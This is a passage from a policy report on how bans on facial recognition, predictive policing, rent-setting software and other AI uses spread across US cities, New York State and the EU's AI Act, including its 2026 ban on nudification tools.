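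These figures are minimums, since police rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, but the bans probably cut use a great deal. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* reports that Long Beach, which is smaller than San Francisco or Austin and had no ban, ran more than 4,000 searches between 2009 and 2020, or over 300 a year. San Francisco's five searches are known because a city law requires the police to report each year on the surveillance technology they use, whereas the evidence in Austin came from public records requests and anonymous sources. The bans also affected prosecutors. Boudin was wary of taking cases that might rest on information the police had obtained illegally.

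Conditions have proved at least as easy to evade. While New Orleans was logging its 13 official searches, or soon afterwards, some of its officers began using live facial recognition through Project NOLA, a private group run by a former policeman. The group has about 5,000 cameras, and the newer ones can alert an operator when a person on a watch list walks past. Stanley (2026) reports in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that officers did this in secret for two years and that it contributed to dozens of arrests, although city law forbade using the technology as a "surveillance tool". The police announced a pause in 2025, but emails show that officers were still sending photos to the group that November. When a researcher complained, the department ruled that such requests did not count as "use". The city council declined to pass a proposed law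 that would have approved the arrangement.

City bans do not bind federal agencies. Minneapolis voted 13 to 0 in 2021 for one of the stricter bans, which covers searches by outside companies. The city still cannot stop federal immigration agents from scanning faces on its streets. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection now use a facial recognition app on their phones. Federal agents have used such tools on protesters, legal observers and people in their own homes, according to Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*.

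### Wrongful arrests

Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit, was the first person known to have been jailed because of a facial recognition error. By May 2024, MacMillan had counted seven people who had sued over arrests based on such errors, six of them Black. Loyola University Chicago's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement* later found at least a dozen cases in which prosecutors or courts had dropped charges after a false match. According to Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026), the ACLU filed two more suits that year, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June.

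Some of the errors would have been obvious to anyone who compared the suspect with the evidence. Jones (2026), a law review article that recommends a warrant requirement, describes a woman named Woodruff whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect pictured was not pregnant. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man they wanted and had been 12 miles away at the time of the crime.

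Detroit and New York have no bans, so a ban might have prevented arrests there. These arrests cannot show that bans work, because few Americans live in cities with bans and police often hide their use of the software. But they do cast doubt on the condition states have adopted most often, that a match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest. Laperruque points out that police can meet this condition with weak supporting evidence that the match itself has influenced. In one case, a New York officer sent a witness a single photo and asked for confirmation.

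News of Williams's arrest helped campaigners outside Detroit win bans in 2020, but Detroit kept its facial recognition software and agreed to tighter rules when it settled his lawsuit in 2024. Its police must now find independent evidence before they put a matched person in a photo line-up, and may not tell the witness about the match.

### Proposals in Congress

Campaigners' most ambitious plan is to extend the bans through Congress. On 25 September 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and three members of the House reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would stop federal agencies from identifying people by their faces, voices, gait or other permanent physical traits until Congress passed a law allowing it. Courts could not admit evidence that agencies gathered in violation of the act, and people could sue over unlawful use of their data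 (IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026)).

The bill would also tie certain federal grants to state and local governments, including police grants, to the adoption of similar moratoriums. The 2020 version named the Byrne programme, a major source of federal money for local police, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). Such conditions can be very effective. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. A ban that spread this way would cover far more police forces than city campaigns have reached. But a state that gave up facial recognition to protect its grants might not agree with the ban, and might bring the software back once the condition lapsed.

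Congress has not passed any version of the bill since Markey and Merkley introduced it in 2020. The sponsors, all Democrats, have changed little, and the security industry opposes the bill. A narrower bill introduced in February 2026 would bar only ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using the technology (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026)). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

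Some Republicans want Congress to override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal law to replace them. In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft that would override at least some of them, according to Biometric Update. These efforts mainly target rules for companies, and Trump's order said that the proposed federal law should not interfere with how state governments buy and use AI themselves. An override with that exception would remove many state rules on AI developers but would probably leave the bans on police facial recognition in place.

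## Whether facial recognition bans reached other tools and private businesses

San Francisco's supervisors included their facial recognition ban in a broader law covering every surveillance tool the city might buy. Other cities banned predictive policing, which is software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Portland, Oregon, also banned some uses of facial recognition by private businesses. Whether these limits spread from the bans on police facial recognition depends partly on which came first.

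### The broad law often came first

Oakland's council set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2015 and asked it to draft a general law on surveillance equipment. Members began drafting in September 2016, according to a report by the City of Oakland (2017), and the council adopted the law in May 2018. Before a city department can use a new surveillance tool, it must write a report on the tool's likely effects and an enforceable policy on its use. The commission reviews both documents and advises the council, which then votes. The law covers license plate readers, gunshot detectors, social media monitoring software and similar tools not yet invented.

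Oakland's council added the facial recognition ban to its surveillance approval law in 2019. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) explains that Berkeley did the same with the approval law it had adopted in 2018. CityLab (2019) credited Oakland's commission with bringing both Oakland and San Francisco close to a ban. In these cities a general rule led to a narrow ban, the reverse of what supporters of narrow bans hope for.

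| Place | Ban on city use of facial recognition | Other limit | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | 2019 | Council approval for surveillance tools, 2018 | Before |
| Oakland | 2019 | Predictive policing, and recognition by voice or gait, 2021 | After |
| Berkeley | 2019 | Council approval, 2018 | Before |
| San Francisco | 2019 | Council approval, 2019 | Same law |
| Santa Cruz | 2020 | Predictive policing, 2020 | Same vote, but police had suspended it in 2017 |
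| New Orleans | 2020 | Predictive policing, 2020 | Same law |
| Boston | 2020 | Council approval, 2021 | After |
| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | Use by businesses open to the public, 2020 | Same day |
| Syracuse, New York | 2020, by mayor's order | Use by businesses, 2026 | After |

### Predictive policing in Santa Cruz and Oakland

Santa Cruz began testing predictive policing in 2011 and suspended it in 2017. In early 2020 Mayor Justin Cummings proposed banning both predictive policing and facial recognition. He did so after taking part in a panel on surveillance and facial recognition, according to *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz*, a press release from the campaign group Oakland Privacy. The council passed both bans in a single 7–0 vote on 23 June.

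A council committee had approved a draft in March, more than two months before police killed George Floyd, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), so the protests that followed did not prompt the proposal. They may have made the vote easier, and Courthouse News reported that the council cited the national reckoning with police violence.

Santa Cruz's council banned facial recognition and predictive policing together, so the first ban did not lead to the second. Earlier facial recognition bans in other cities may have helped the predictive policing ban pass. Cummings seems to have come to predictive policing through facial recognition, and the ACLU and EFF, which had backed the earlier bans, supported this one too. The ban also changed little for the police, who had stopped using predictive policing software three years earlier. Police Chief Andy Mills, quoted in Route Fifty's *Santa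 Cruz bans predictive policing* (2020), said the software could have been effective if used to work with residents, but "that didn't happen".

Nine days after the Santa Cruz vote, Oakland's commission had bans on predictive policing and on biometric surveillance beyond facial recognition on its agenda. The council adopted both unanimously in January 2021. In the text, Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), members reason by analogy from faces to other measurements. They cite a laser, being tested by the American military, that identifies people by their heartbeat from up to 200 metres away, and software, being tested by Chinese police, that recognises people by their walk. The council kept its definition of facial recognition and added a category for recognising people, or inferring their emotions, from any bodily or behavioural trait measured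 at a distance. EFF believed Oakland was the first city to ban government use of voice recognition.

Oakland's later ban on predictive policing and biometric surveillance is the best evidence that a facial recognition ban reached other tools. The same commission, chaired by the campaigner Brian Hofer, worked on both laws, and the second extends the wording of the first. But the police were not using heartbeat lasers, and the council exempted methods they relied on, including fingerprints, the crime laboratory's biometric work and maps of past crime. KTVU's *Oakland 1st to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance tech* reports that Hofer and others worked with the police and city attorneys on the bans, though the groups disagreed about some changes.

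Some cities that never banned facial recognition also dropped predictive policing programmes. Los Angeles ended two after audits and public criticism, and Chicago dropped its list of people supposedly at high risk of involvement in violence after evaluators found little evidence that it reduced crime, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). Santa Cruz and Oakland might therefore have given up predictive policing software even without a ban.

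### Plate readers, drones and the approval laws

Cities that had banned facial recognition went on to buy licence-plate readers. San Francisco announced 400 of them in 2024. That March, its voters let police use drones more freely and try out new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. Oakland's council approved a new contract with Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate readers, in December 2025. Some states restrict these tools, but often under laws that predate the facial recognition bans. New Hampshire restricted plate readers in 2007, and Florida began requiring warrants for most police drone flights in 2013.

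Immigration enforcement has done more than the facial recognition bans to turn cities against license plate readers. According to the American Immigration Council and IRIS (2026), Syracuse's police had inadvertently joined Flock's national network, which opened local drivers' data to millions of searches, including thousands related to immigration. The city council blocked Flock's readers in March 2026 but chose Axon to replace Flock as the supplier. Some residents objected to using plate readers from any company.

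The approval laws cover more tools than the bans do, but they rarely stop a tool that the police want. San Diego's privacy board advised against streetlight cameras with plate readers in 2023, and the city council approved them anyway. New York City's weaker law requires the police to disclose their tools but not to seek approval. The council expanded it in 2025, and police must now name every outside body that receives their data (New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package*). Police may not disclose information even when they are required to. Syracuse's police never posted the plate-reader policy that oversight rules had called for four years earlier, according to the local news site Central Current.

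Approval laws work best as support for a ban. San Francisco's approval law requires annual reports, which revealed forbidden facial recognition searches. An approval law also gives a city a forum for discussing the next tool, such as Oakland's commission. Evidence from Oakland suggests that this kind of standing body did more than any single ban to extend restrictions from one technology to another.

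### Portland and the first ban on businesses

On 9 September 2020 Portland's council passed two ordinances, one for city departments and one for businesses open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The council declared an emergency so that it could take "simultaneous action" on both, according to the business ordinance (City of Portland (2020)). It cited the misidentification of women and people of colour, and the wish of residents and visitors to use public spaces anonymously. Campaigners had made both arguments against police use, and they were easy to extend to shops because neither depends on who owns the camera.

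People can sue a business that breaks the ban for up to $1,000 a day. The ordinance is meant to last until the city adopts a way to regulate the technology, and it was still in the city code in January 2026.

No new wave of bans followed Portland's decision for more than five years, though the law firm Akin had thought the decision might signal one (Kohne and Kocsis (2020), in *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*). Baltimore banned private use in 2021 but exempted its police, and let the ban expire at the end of 2022.

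### How a sign in a supermarket led to bans in New York State

A disclosure rule led to the next bans covering businesses. Since 2021 New York City has required businesses that collect customers' biometric data to post a sign saying so. In January 2026 the news site Gothamist reported that the supermarket chain Wegmans had put up such signs. Reporters in Buffalo then asked whether Wegmans was scanning shoppers there too, and the company did not answer.

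Lawrence Dupre, a legislator in Erie County, which includes Buffalo, told Next City that "silence" from Wegmans drove the initial response (*Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back*). Dupre's first draft copied New York City's disclosure rule, but Dupre then decided that a sign amounted to permission to collect the data and proposed a ban instead. This is unusually direct evidence that one rule led to another. It fits one of the routes Volokh lists, in which a first law makes information available that changes the case for a second. But the first law here was a disclosure rule unrelated to police.

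Erie County's ban on businesses collecting customers' biometric data took effect on 5 June 2026. Businesses that hold such data must report and destroy it. Violations carry fines of $1,000 a day, or $5,000 a day for failing to destroy old data. The county's executive, Mark Poloncarz, argued that people can replace a stolen card number but not a face (BTPM's *Poloncarz signs Erie County's biometrics privacy law into effect* (2026)), much as Illinois legislators had in 2008. The law exempts government agencies, banks and data about employees, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Erie County Becomes First County In New York State To Ban Collection* (2026). Shops may still film customers if they do not use software to identify them. WBEN's *Erie County's biometrics ban may end up in court* reports that experts expect a legal challenge.

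Two nearby counties chose to require signs disclosing facial recognition rather than ban it. Onondaga County, which includes Syracuse, passed a disclosure law in 2026 that has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Monroe County, where Wegmans has its headquarters, voted unanimously for a similar rule in September (Fanelli (2026), in *New law will require Monroe County stores to declare use of facial recognition software*).

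Syracuse's council went further than its county, voting unanimously on 18 May 2026 to ban biometric surveillance in most businesses, with an exemption for financial institutions. The measure would let customers sue for up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Sharon Owens then had to hold a public hearing before deciding whether to sign it, and two-thirds of the council could override a veto, according to WRVO's *Syracuse lawmakers vote unanimously to ban use of biometric technology by businesses* (2026).

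Mayor Ben Walsh had already barred Syracuse's departments in 2020 from using biometric, facial recognition and "whole-body gesture analysis" tools. But the sponsors of the business ban cited Wegmans and federal agents who scan people's faces, rather than Walsh's order. Jimmy Monto, one of the sponsors, said the council was "not there yet" on a law covering the police, partly because the business ban also covers fingerprints (Central Current's *Syracuse lawmakers move to ban biometric surveillance in public places*). Any later mayor could cancel Walsh's order, and a few days before the vote another councillor, Helen Hudson, said the council needed to discuss making it permanent. If it does make the order permanent, the debate over businesses will have helped to strengthen a limit on government.

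### The wording of the New York bills

Syracuse's sponsors took their text from a bill that State Senator Rachel May introduced in 2025, and the bill's wording is the clearest link between police bans and business bans. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) defines "surveillance information" to include assessments of a person's "sentiment, state of mind or level of dangerousness". California's 2019 limit on facial recognition in police body cameras used almost the same definition. May's bill also lets criminal defendants ask a court to exclude evidence gathered in violation of it, a provision better suited to a law about police than one about shops. California's limit has lapsed, but drafters could still reuse its definitions.

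The bill's consent section requires written notice and a "written release," in wording that closely follows the Illinois act of 2008. The shared wording shows that the drafters had read that act, but not that they would have left shops unregulated without it. The Wegmans signs better explain why Syracuse acted when it did.

In New York City, Councilmember Shahana Hanif has sponsored a bill to ban businesses from using facial recognition since 2023. The current version would let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. By August 2026, it had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration (Lane, 2026, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*). Much of the anger over businesses' use of the technology concerned Madison Square Garden, whose owner has used it to turn away lawyers from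 firms that are suing the company.

As of August, Speaker Julie Menin, whose backing the facial recognition bill needs, had not endorsed it. On 12 November the council instead passed Menin's own ban on surveillance pricing, the use of a customer's personal data to set the price they see. The next day the campaign group S.T.O.P. was still calling for the facial recognition bill (Owen (2026), in *S.T.O.P. Applauds NYC Council Ban On Surveillance Pricing*). A companion bill on residential buildings had not passed either.

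Campaigners are pressing for four separate state bills, on police, landlords, schools and businesses. None has become law. May's business bill has been in a Senate committee since January 2026, and a bill to ban police use has been in one since February. Unless legislators pass them, both will lapse when the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of December. The Senate has passed a bill to study facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *New York senate advances facial recognition study bill*.

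Campaigners use the older bans as precedents. On its website, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the Ban the Scan coalition lists Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis and concludes that New York should be next. S.T.O.P. has told the city to catch up with Syracuse. But Erie County banned businesses from using the technology without banning the police from using it, and New York City may do the same. If private bans simply grew out of police bans, we would expect the police ban to come first. Shops seem to have become easier to restrict, because councils have heard from police that the software solves crimes and are warier of restricting the police.

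### The companies' pauses

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on facial recognition within four days in June 2020, about two weeks after George Floyd's death. The timing suggests that the protests over his death were the immediate cause, although Amazon employees and the ACLU had been pressing Amazon since 2018.

| Company | Announcement in June 2020 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
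| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software | In 2023 it won a British government contract worth £54.7 million for a system that matches faces and fingerprints |
| Amazon | Paused police use of its face-matching service, Rekognition, for a year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021, but only for police face matching in criminal investigations |
| Microsoft | Would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated it | Congress has passed no such law, and in 2024 the company also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

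Amazon and Microsoft have kept their limits for more than six years, and Microsoft applied its limit to a newer product. IBM denied that the British contract broke its promise, saying the system was not a tool for mass surveillance.

None of the three gave up much business. Microsoft said it had not been selling the software to American police, and Amazon had few known police customers. The specialist firms that supplied most police forces, such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, kept selling. The pauses seem to have spread among a few companies with prominent brands and little police business, but not to the companies that depended on police.

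In 2022, Microsoft withdrew features that guessed a person's emotions, age or gender from a photo. It explained that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are or on whether a face reveals them. Microsoft had given a different reason for refusing to sell facial recognition to police, so the 2022 withdrawal is weak evidence that the earlier restriction spread.

### Rent-setting software

Bans on rent-setting software show how widely a ban on an algorithm can spread without an earlier ban on a similar tool. Landlords give a company such as RealPage private data on their rents and vacancies, and its software recommends what each should charge. Critics say this lets competitors fix prices without speaking to each other. RealPage says landlords can reject the recommendations.

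San Francisco became the first city to ban rent-setting software in September 2024. Philadelphia followed that October, and Minneapolis, Berkeley, Jersey City and Seattle in the first half of 2025. Colorado's legislature passed a statewide ban, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May 2025. New York became the first state with a ban in October 2025. RealPage has sued both Berkeley and New York State, arguing that the bans violate its freedom of speech.

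Aaron Peskin, who proposed San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, also proposed its ban on rent-setting software. Among cities that banned rent-setting software, San Francisco, Berkeley and Minneapolis had already banned police facial recognition, while Philadelphia, Jersey City and Seattle had not. Shared politics could also explain this overlap, since progressive cities were more likely to adopt either kind of ban.

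The backers' arguments suggest that the bans grew out of housing politics. The news organisation ProPublica investigated RealPage in 2022, and the Justice Department sued the company under competition law in August 2024, days before San Francisco's final vote. Tenant groups campaigned for the bans, and sponsors talked about high rents and price-fixing rather than surveillance. Peskin, a longtime ally of tenants, was running for mayor that year. His interest in both subjects explains the shared sponsor better than any influence of the first ban on the second.

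The later laws on prices more plausibly grew out of earlier ones. In October 2025 California restricted the use of shared pricing algorithms to fix prices in any industry. New York State passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price, and its Senate passed a ban on surveillance pricing in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Industry-Wide Surveillance Pricing Ban to Advance in NY Senate* (2026) reports that the ban builds on the disclosure law. The ban and the state's biometric bill have the same sponsor, May. As with the Wegmans signs, New York legislators first required companies to disclose the practice and then pursued a ban.

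## The European Union's list of banned AI practices and its influence, 2021 to 2026

The European Union put its bans on uses of AI into a single list, Article 5 of its AI Act, whereas American cities and states have passed theirs one at a time. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed four bans in April 2021. The final law of 2024 had eight, which took effect on 2 February 2025, and legislators added two more in 2026. A large company that breaks one can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

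The EU's list of banned AI practices has more than doubled in five years, and legislators in other countries have copied parts of it. At first sight, it is the best example of an AI ban spreading.

### The eight original bans

The table summarises Article 5 as legislators passed it in 2024, based on the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

| Practice | What the ban covers | What stays lawful |
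|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, or probably will | Manipulation that does no significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting people's behaviour, with the same kind of harm, by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Scores that lead only to proportionate treatment in a related setting |
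| Predicting crime | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Face scraping | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection, and police databases of mugshots |
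| Inferring emotions | Doing so at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and uses in other places |
| Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering biometric datasets that someone acquired lawfully |
| Live biometric identification | Police use in places open to the public | Three exceptions, and searches of recorded images |

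Several bans contain a condition that greatly narrows them. A chatbot that tricks a lonely user out of their savings would probably meet the test of significant harm, but an app that keeps people scrolling longer than they intended probably would not. Police can avoid the ban on predicting crime by not relying on profiling alone. Software that forecasts where crime will happen, which Santa Cruz and Oakland banned, generally falls outside it because it does not assess individuals.

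Other bans depend on the setting. Article 5 prohibits an employer from using software to infer whether a call-centre worker sounds bored, but not from using it on the customer.

### How four bans became eight

The Commission's original four bans covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live biometric identification by police. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits the EU's data protection bodies, and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now, with an important part in the changes that followed. In June 2021 two of those bodies asked for a ban on automatically recognising people in public by their face, voice or gait. They also wanted to ban most emotion recognition and the use of biometric data to sort people into groups. The European Parliament adopted most of this in June 2023 and added bans on face scraping and predictive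 policing. The member states' governments wanted more freedom for their police, and the two sides agreed on the final list that December.

Each of the four new bans had roots outside the list:

- The ban on face scraping followed action against Clearview AI. Barbieri and Macarie, in *Faces at Stakes*, list decisions by the French and Italian data protection authorities in 2022, which found its scraping unlawful and fined it. Article 5 turned their conclusion about one company into a rule for all.
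- The ban on biometric categorisation protects nearly the same traits that EU data protection law already treated as sensitive, including political opinions, union membership and sexual orientation.
- The ban on predicting crime rests on the presumption of innocence. Parliament had called for a ban on predicting individuals' behaviour in 2021, in a resolution on AI and the police.
- The ban on inferring emotions reflects doubts about whether the software works, which Microsoft also gave as its reason for withdrawing such features in 2022, and the weak position of workers and students, who can rarely refuse.

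The bans on face scraping and biometric categorisation are good examples of grafting, though legislators grafted them more onto data protection law than onto the first four bans. The list still helped, because once the Commission had accepted that some uses of AI were unacceptable, campaigners could ask for another entry without first having to persuade anyone that some uses should be banned.

Legislators also widened two of the original four bans. The Commission had proposed to ban social scoring only by public authorities, but the final ban covers companies too. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities originally covered age and disability, and legislators added a person's social or economic situation.

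The bans are weaker where governments had a use to protect. Parliament's version would have banned emotion recognition by police and border guards, but the final one does not. The bans on police use also have a different legal basis. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that they rest on the EU's power over data protection, while the rest of the list rests on its power to regulate the internal market. As a result, Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from EU law on police cooperation, are largely exempt from the limits on live facial recognition.

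### Live facial recognition by police

In early 2020, months after San Francisco's ban, a leaked draft showed the Commission considering a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places, but it dropped the idea. The final law limits one kind of facial recognition, and almost every word of the limit excludes some uses.

The ban on live facial recognition covers only "real-time" systems, which capture, compare and identify faces without a significant delay. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, points out that the Act doesn't define a significant delay, so authorities have to judge case by case. The system must also be "remote", which excludes a passport gate where a traveller presents their face to a scanner. It must be used in a place open to the public and for law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers falls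 under data protection law instead. The other seven bans cover selling a system as well as using it, but this one covers only use, so a European company can still sell live facial recognition, including to police forces abroad.

Police may still use real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, where strictly necessary, for three purposes: to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for someone suspected of one of 16 serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Commission had proposed a list of 32 crimes and a threshold of three years, so Parliament won a narrower exception.

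Police can rely on these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing them. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit where and when they use it and whom they search for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

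In March 2025, a month after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Attending a banned march is not one of the 16 crimes, so whether a search would breach Article 5 could depend on how long the police waited before running it.

#### Searches of recorded images

By Tracol's count, police in 16 member states, including Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands, already search recorded images, and he expects police in four more to start. Hungary's database holds 30 million photos and Italy's 17 million. Austrian police identified 83 suspects in 581 searches. In 2021 the Dutch police had to delete 218,000 photos that they had wrongly kept.

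The Act treats these searches as high-risk but does not ban them. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours afterwards. They need no approval for the most common police search, which is identifying an unknown suspect for the first time from verifiable facts linked to the crime.

Even these lighter rules are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but that year's amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. National law and the EU's data protection rules for police still apply in the meantime.

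Using facial recognition on recorded images can do as much damage as using it live. Tracol discusses the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who staged a peaceful one-person protest. Moscow police used facial recognition to help identify him from images of the protest posted online, and later to help arrest him in the underground. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his right to private life.

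European legislators thus put their strictest limit on a tool that few of their police forces used regularly and their lightest on one that many relied on, as we would expect from the selection effect. Tracol calls the result a partial ban with many broad exceptions and thinks European and American rules are converging on regulation.

### The 2026 ban on tools that make sexual images

Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation meant mainly to simplify it. They kept the wording of the eight existing bans and added two, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One covers AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's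 *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

A company breaks the law if its system is intended for making such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without much technical skill and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore fall under the ban even if its makers never intended it to undress anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) suggests precautions such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output. These must be in line with the state of the art and demonstrably work.

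The ban doesn't cover cartoons, unidentifiable people, or pictures that don't show intimate parts. Someone may brighten an existing nude photo but not make it more explicit. Police and safety testers may generate child abuse material where national law gives them a defence. The AI Act doesn't apply to private individuals who use a tool for personal reasons, so national criminal law has to deal with a teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate.

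#### The list's own logic, or a scandal?

The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans regularly, and the 2026 regulation cites this requirement. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to the widespread use of "nudification" apps but not to any particular scandal. By this account, the list grew as its drafters had planned.

The timing suggests that the EU banned AI "nudifier" apps in response to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no new ban. Around the new year, X users had Grok produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. Within months both Parliament and the member states' governments had added a ban to their versions. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara,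 an Irish member of the European Parliament and a rapporteur on the amendment, with leading the push for the ban. Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

The reasons in the recitals also draw little on the list's other entries. They refer to sexual violence, dignity and children's rights, and align the bans with EU criminal law on child abuse and violence against women. Other governments acted without such a list. In December 2025, just before the Grok scandal, Britain announced plans to ban nudification tools, and Texas had already passed a narrower ban.

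The European ban would probably have come in some form even without the list, but the list let lawmakers add it to a law that already had heavy fines and regulators. The EU can also amend its laws without every government's agreement, whereas the parties to the blinding laser ban have been unable to extend it for 30 years, partly because they decide by consensus.

The regulation that lengthened the list also weakened much of the rest of the Act, at least for a time. It postponed by at least 16 months the duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring software and emotion recognition in places where it remains lawful. Legislators found it easier to ban tools that hardly anyone would defend than to apply detailed rules to tools that many businesses sell.

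### Companies can comply in Europe alone

EU rules have often spread because global companies found it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and the EU's data protection law is a standard example. The effect may be weaker for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that companies had to rebuild their systems to comply with data protection law, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork.

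Bans are also easy to confine to one market, because a company can switch off a feature there, as Ring did with face recognition on its doorbells. X responded to the Grok scandal with one global change and one local one. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop all users from using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing, but would block the generation of such images only where they were illegal.

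The 2026 bans may spread further than the others if companies comply by changing the model itself. A model trained to refuse requests for banned images will refuse them in every country unless the company makes a second version. A filter on the finished images can differ by country, and the regulation allows either approach if it works.

### Twenty governments compared

Schwab and colleagues also offer the most systematic evidence of what other governments have banned. They studied 20 "middle powers" that host no developer of the most advanced models. These were the EU and 19 countries and territories, including France, India, Kenya and Brazil. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each place for provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks. They read laws, bills, guidance and strategies in the original text, coded each provision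 separately and asked outside experts to check the results. They also recorded where they had looked and found nothing. They excluded military and national security rules.

They found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by target.

| Target | Prohibitions | Share | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 | 71% | A particular application, such as scoring people's social behaviour |
| Capability | 24 | 19% | Something a system is able to do, whatever its use |
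| Outcome | 13 | 10% | A harmful result, whatever the design or intention |

About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. The distinction between uses and capabilities affects enforcement because a regulator can test a model for a dangerous capability before release, but can usually catch a forbidden use only after somebody has tried it. More than half of all prohibitions (56%) do not specify who would notice a breach.

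The study then compared the prohibitions with the "red lines" that campaigners want governments to agree on internationally. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, reports agreement on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control over AI systems, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and lethal autonomous weapons. Only 43% of the prohibitions (about 55) fall into any of these areas. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, largely from non-binding ethics documents.

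Eight of the EU's Article 5 provisions, including those on face scraping and live identification, match none of the six areas. The campaigners mention mass surveillance as an example of a red line, but it is not one of the six. A broader list of seven areas, from a meeting called the Athens Roundtable, includes human rights and justice and raises the match to 54%.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that prohibitions are most common where existing domestic law, such as criminal law or online safety rules, could accommodate them. That fits the history of Article 5, which draws heavily on data protection law. It is also a reason to doubt that bans on surveillance or manipulation will lead to bans on the most dangerous capabilities, which have no such body of domestic law to build on.

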